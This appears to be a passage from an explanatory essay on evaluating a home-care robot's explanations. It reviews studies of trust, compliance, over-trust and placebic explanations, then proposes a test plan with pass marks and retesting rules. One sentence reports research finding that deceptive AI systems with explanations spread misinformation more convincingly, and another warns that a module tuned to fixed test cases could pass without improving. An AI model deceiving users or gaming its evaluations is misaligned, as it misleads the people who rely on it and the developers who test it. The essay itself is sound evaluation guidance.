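In other experiments, giving an explanation worked better than giving none. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that making a robot more explainable raised trust and acceptance, and the optimisation study also found an increase in trust. Winikoff's result doesn't overturn these findings, but it shows that a developer can't assume every explanation is better than none.

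The experiment has two large gaps for Mrs Hall's robot. None of the six situations showed a machine making an obvious mistake, so higher trust was reasonable. Shorter explanations might raise trust in a faulty robot just as much. The participants were also mostly young. Of the 104, 72 were under 35, only seven were 55 or older, and nobody had reached 75.

### When explanations reduce compliance

A care company might judge an explanation by whether Mrs Hall takes her tablet afterwards. But in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) found that explanations could reduce compliance. Forty-eight children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes could use a health app at home for two and a half to three months. In the app, an on-screen version of a robot suggested activities such as a quiz about blood sugar. Sometimes it gave no reason, sometimes it told the child what it wanted them to learn, and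 sometimes it added that this would make it happy.

The children followed 23% of the suggestions that came without an explanation and 9% of those that came with one. This result is suggestive at best, because the comparison included only about 15 children and Kaptein's tests between the three styles became inconclusive once he corrected for multiple comparisons.

He suggests that the children may not have read the longer text, that the explanation may have made them stubborn, or that they may have thought they already knew what the activity would teach. If the last reason is right, the explanation was useful, because it helped them skip something they didn't need. Compliance is therefore no better than trust as a measure of usefulness. Mrs Hall might refuse a tablet more often because she understands the robot better, and a company that counted tablets taken would record this as a failure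 of the explanation module.

### Over-trust and empty explanations

Over-trust means trusting a robot more than it deserves. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) points out that how much people trust a robot does not show how trustworthy it is. Testing for over-trust requires situations where the robot is wrong, or at least where people have good reason to doubt it.

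Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a situation similar to Mrs Hall's. They showed 176 people, with an average age of 41, a video of a home healthcare robot reminding a fictional user to take medicine at 4 pm, when the user remembers the time as 5 pm. In one version the robot simply gives the time. In another it explains the discrepancy with records showing that somebody changed the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account.

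Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. The explanation reduced the share of people who blamed the user's memory from half to 22%, and raised the share who suspected that somebody had altered the information from about 5% to 35%. However, it did not significantly change which time people chose or how much they trusted the robot.

The video did not establish which time was correct, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. Over-trust is clearer among people who doubted the robot but followed it anyway. Of those who thought somebody had altered the information, 34% still chose the robot's time, as did 46% of those who blamed a fault in the robot. Participants were imagining themselves as the user, and might be more careful with their own medicine. Still, a developer who asked only whether people understood the discrepancy would have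 missed that many of them chose the robot's time despite it.

Explanations with no useful content can be persuasive too. Psychologists call them placebic, after placebo pills. An example for Mrs Hall would be "I messaged your daughter because my program decided to message her." Ellen Langer and colleagues studied the effects of such explanations between people as early as 1978, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises later research on AI systems. One study found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with a program's classifications than no explanation did, and another found that they could cause misplaced trust. But in a third study, they increased trust only when people believed that the explanation came from a human.

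*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a good way to test whether explanations are useful. Participants used some technical information to judge how large a prediction program's error was. Some also received an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and others received one written for a different case.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
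| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation made people significantly more accurate. The real one made them significantly more confident, and the swapped one's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two, so people's confidence would have been a poor guide to whether the explanation belonged to the case. The participants were not working with robots, but developers can easily copy the method.

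One reason may be that people treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence without checking what it contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research that reached this conclusion and also found that, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise cites findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Explanations can also help a system that misleads on purpose, as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found for misinformation.

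*Beyond Explainable AI* recommends making people stop and consider why a recommendation might be wrong. Mrs Hall's robot could ask, "Did I mishear you?" before it sends a message. This question would probably prevent more mistakes than a longer explanation afterwards.

### A test plan for Mrs Hall's robot

The pass marks below are judgements, and a developer could reasonably choose stricter ones. Setting them before the tests begin matters most.

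| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The stated cause was real | 200 decisions | At least 189 explanations hold up |
| Irrelevant changes have no effect | The same 200 decisions | The action changes in no more than 4 |
| People can predict the robot | 12 new evenings without explanations | Real explanations beat both comparison groups by 10 percentage points |
| People spot and overrule mistakes | 12 evenings with explanations, 6 of them with a mistake | People with real explanations spot and overrule at least 10 points more mistakes than either comparison group, and overrule no more than 5 points more correct decisions |

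**Cases.** The 200 decisions should be a random sample of those that affected somebody, such as sending a message, skipping a reminder or accepting a refusal. If the developer sampled from everything the robot did, easy explanations about steering round chairs would dominate the score. One home will not produce enough of these decisions quickly, so the developer will also need simulated evenings and logs from other homes whose residents agree to share them.

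With 189 successes out of 200, the lower end of the Wilson interval is just above 90%. With only 40 decisions, the module would need a perfect score for the lower end to exceed 90%. The developer should check every failure for a second sufficient cause, using the same procedure each time. If the module falsely explains why the robot sent a message to another person, the developer should delay the release until they have found the fault, even if there are more than 189 successes. "I don't know why" should count separately and make up no more than 5% of answers, or the module could pass by explaining only the easy decisions.

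The plan needs about 150 people aged 65 or over, including some with hearing or sight loss, randomly divided into three groups. One group gets real explanations, one gets explanations swapped in from other evenings, and one gets none. If the swapped explanations work as well as the real ones, the module has failed. The evenings should be fictional, and the researchers must tell participants about the swapped explanations afterwards.

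The developer needs about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Edmonds and colleagues' experiment, where the written summary raised correct predictions from 48.1% to 59.3%. This assumes a similar spread of scores. For both tests with people, the 95% interval for each improvement should also lie entirely above zero. Participants first see six practice evenings with their group's type of explanation. With the 24 test evenings, that makes 30 short cases, which is probably too tiring for one session, so the researchers should split them over two days.

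Even if the explanations pass on average, Mrs Hall may not understand her own robot. At each three-monthly care review, the care manager can ask her, "What will it do if you refuse your tablet twice tomorrow?" If she doesn't know, the manager should explain the answer to her and tell the developer which explanation failed.

**Retesting.** The developer should repeat both truth tests after every update to the learned weights, the speech software or a language model, even if the ethical settings haven't changed. Each decision needs three replays, so 200 decisions take 600 runs, or ten minutes at one second each. A model whose choices involve chance might need 20 runs of each replay, which would take about three hours and 20 minutes and could still be done overnight. The developer should replace half the cases each time, because a module tuned to the same 200 decisions could pass without getting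 better at explaining new ones.

The tests with people can't run overnight, because recruiting and testing 150 older people takes weeks. The developer should repeat them, with new participants, whenever an update changes the wording of the explanations or the robot's action in more than 5% of the cases, since people who had learned to predict the old robot may now be wrong. If the robot's ethical behaviour changed every night, each version would be replaced before its tests were finished. The developer should therefore collect such changes into a few releases a year and have the robot tell Mrs Hall what will be different before each one takes effect.
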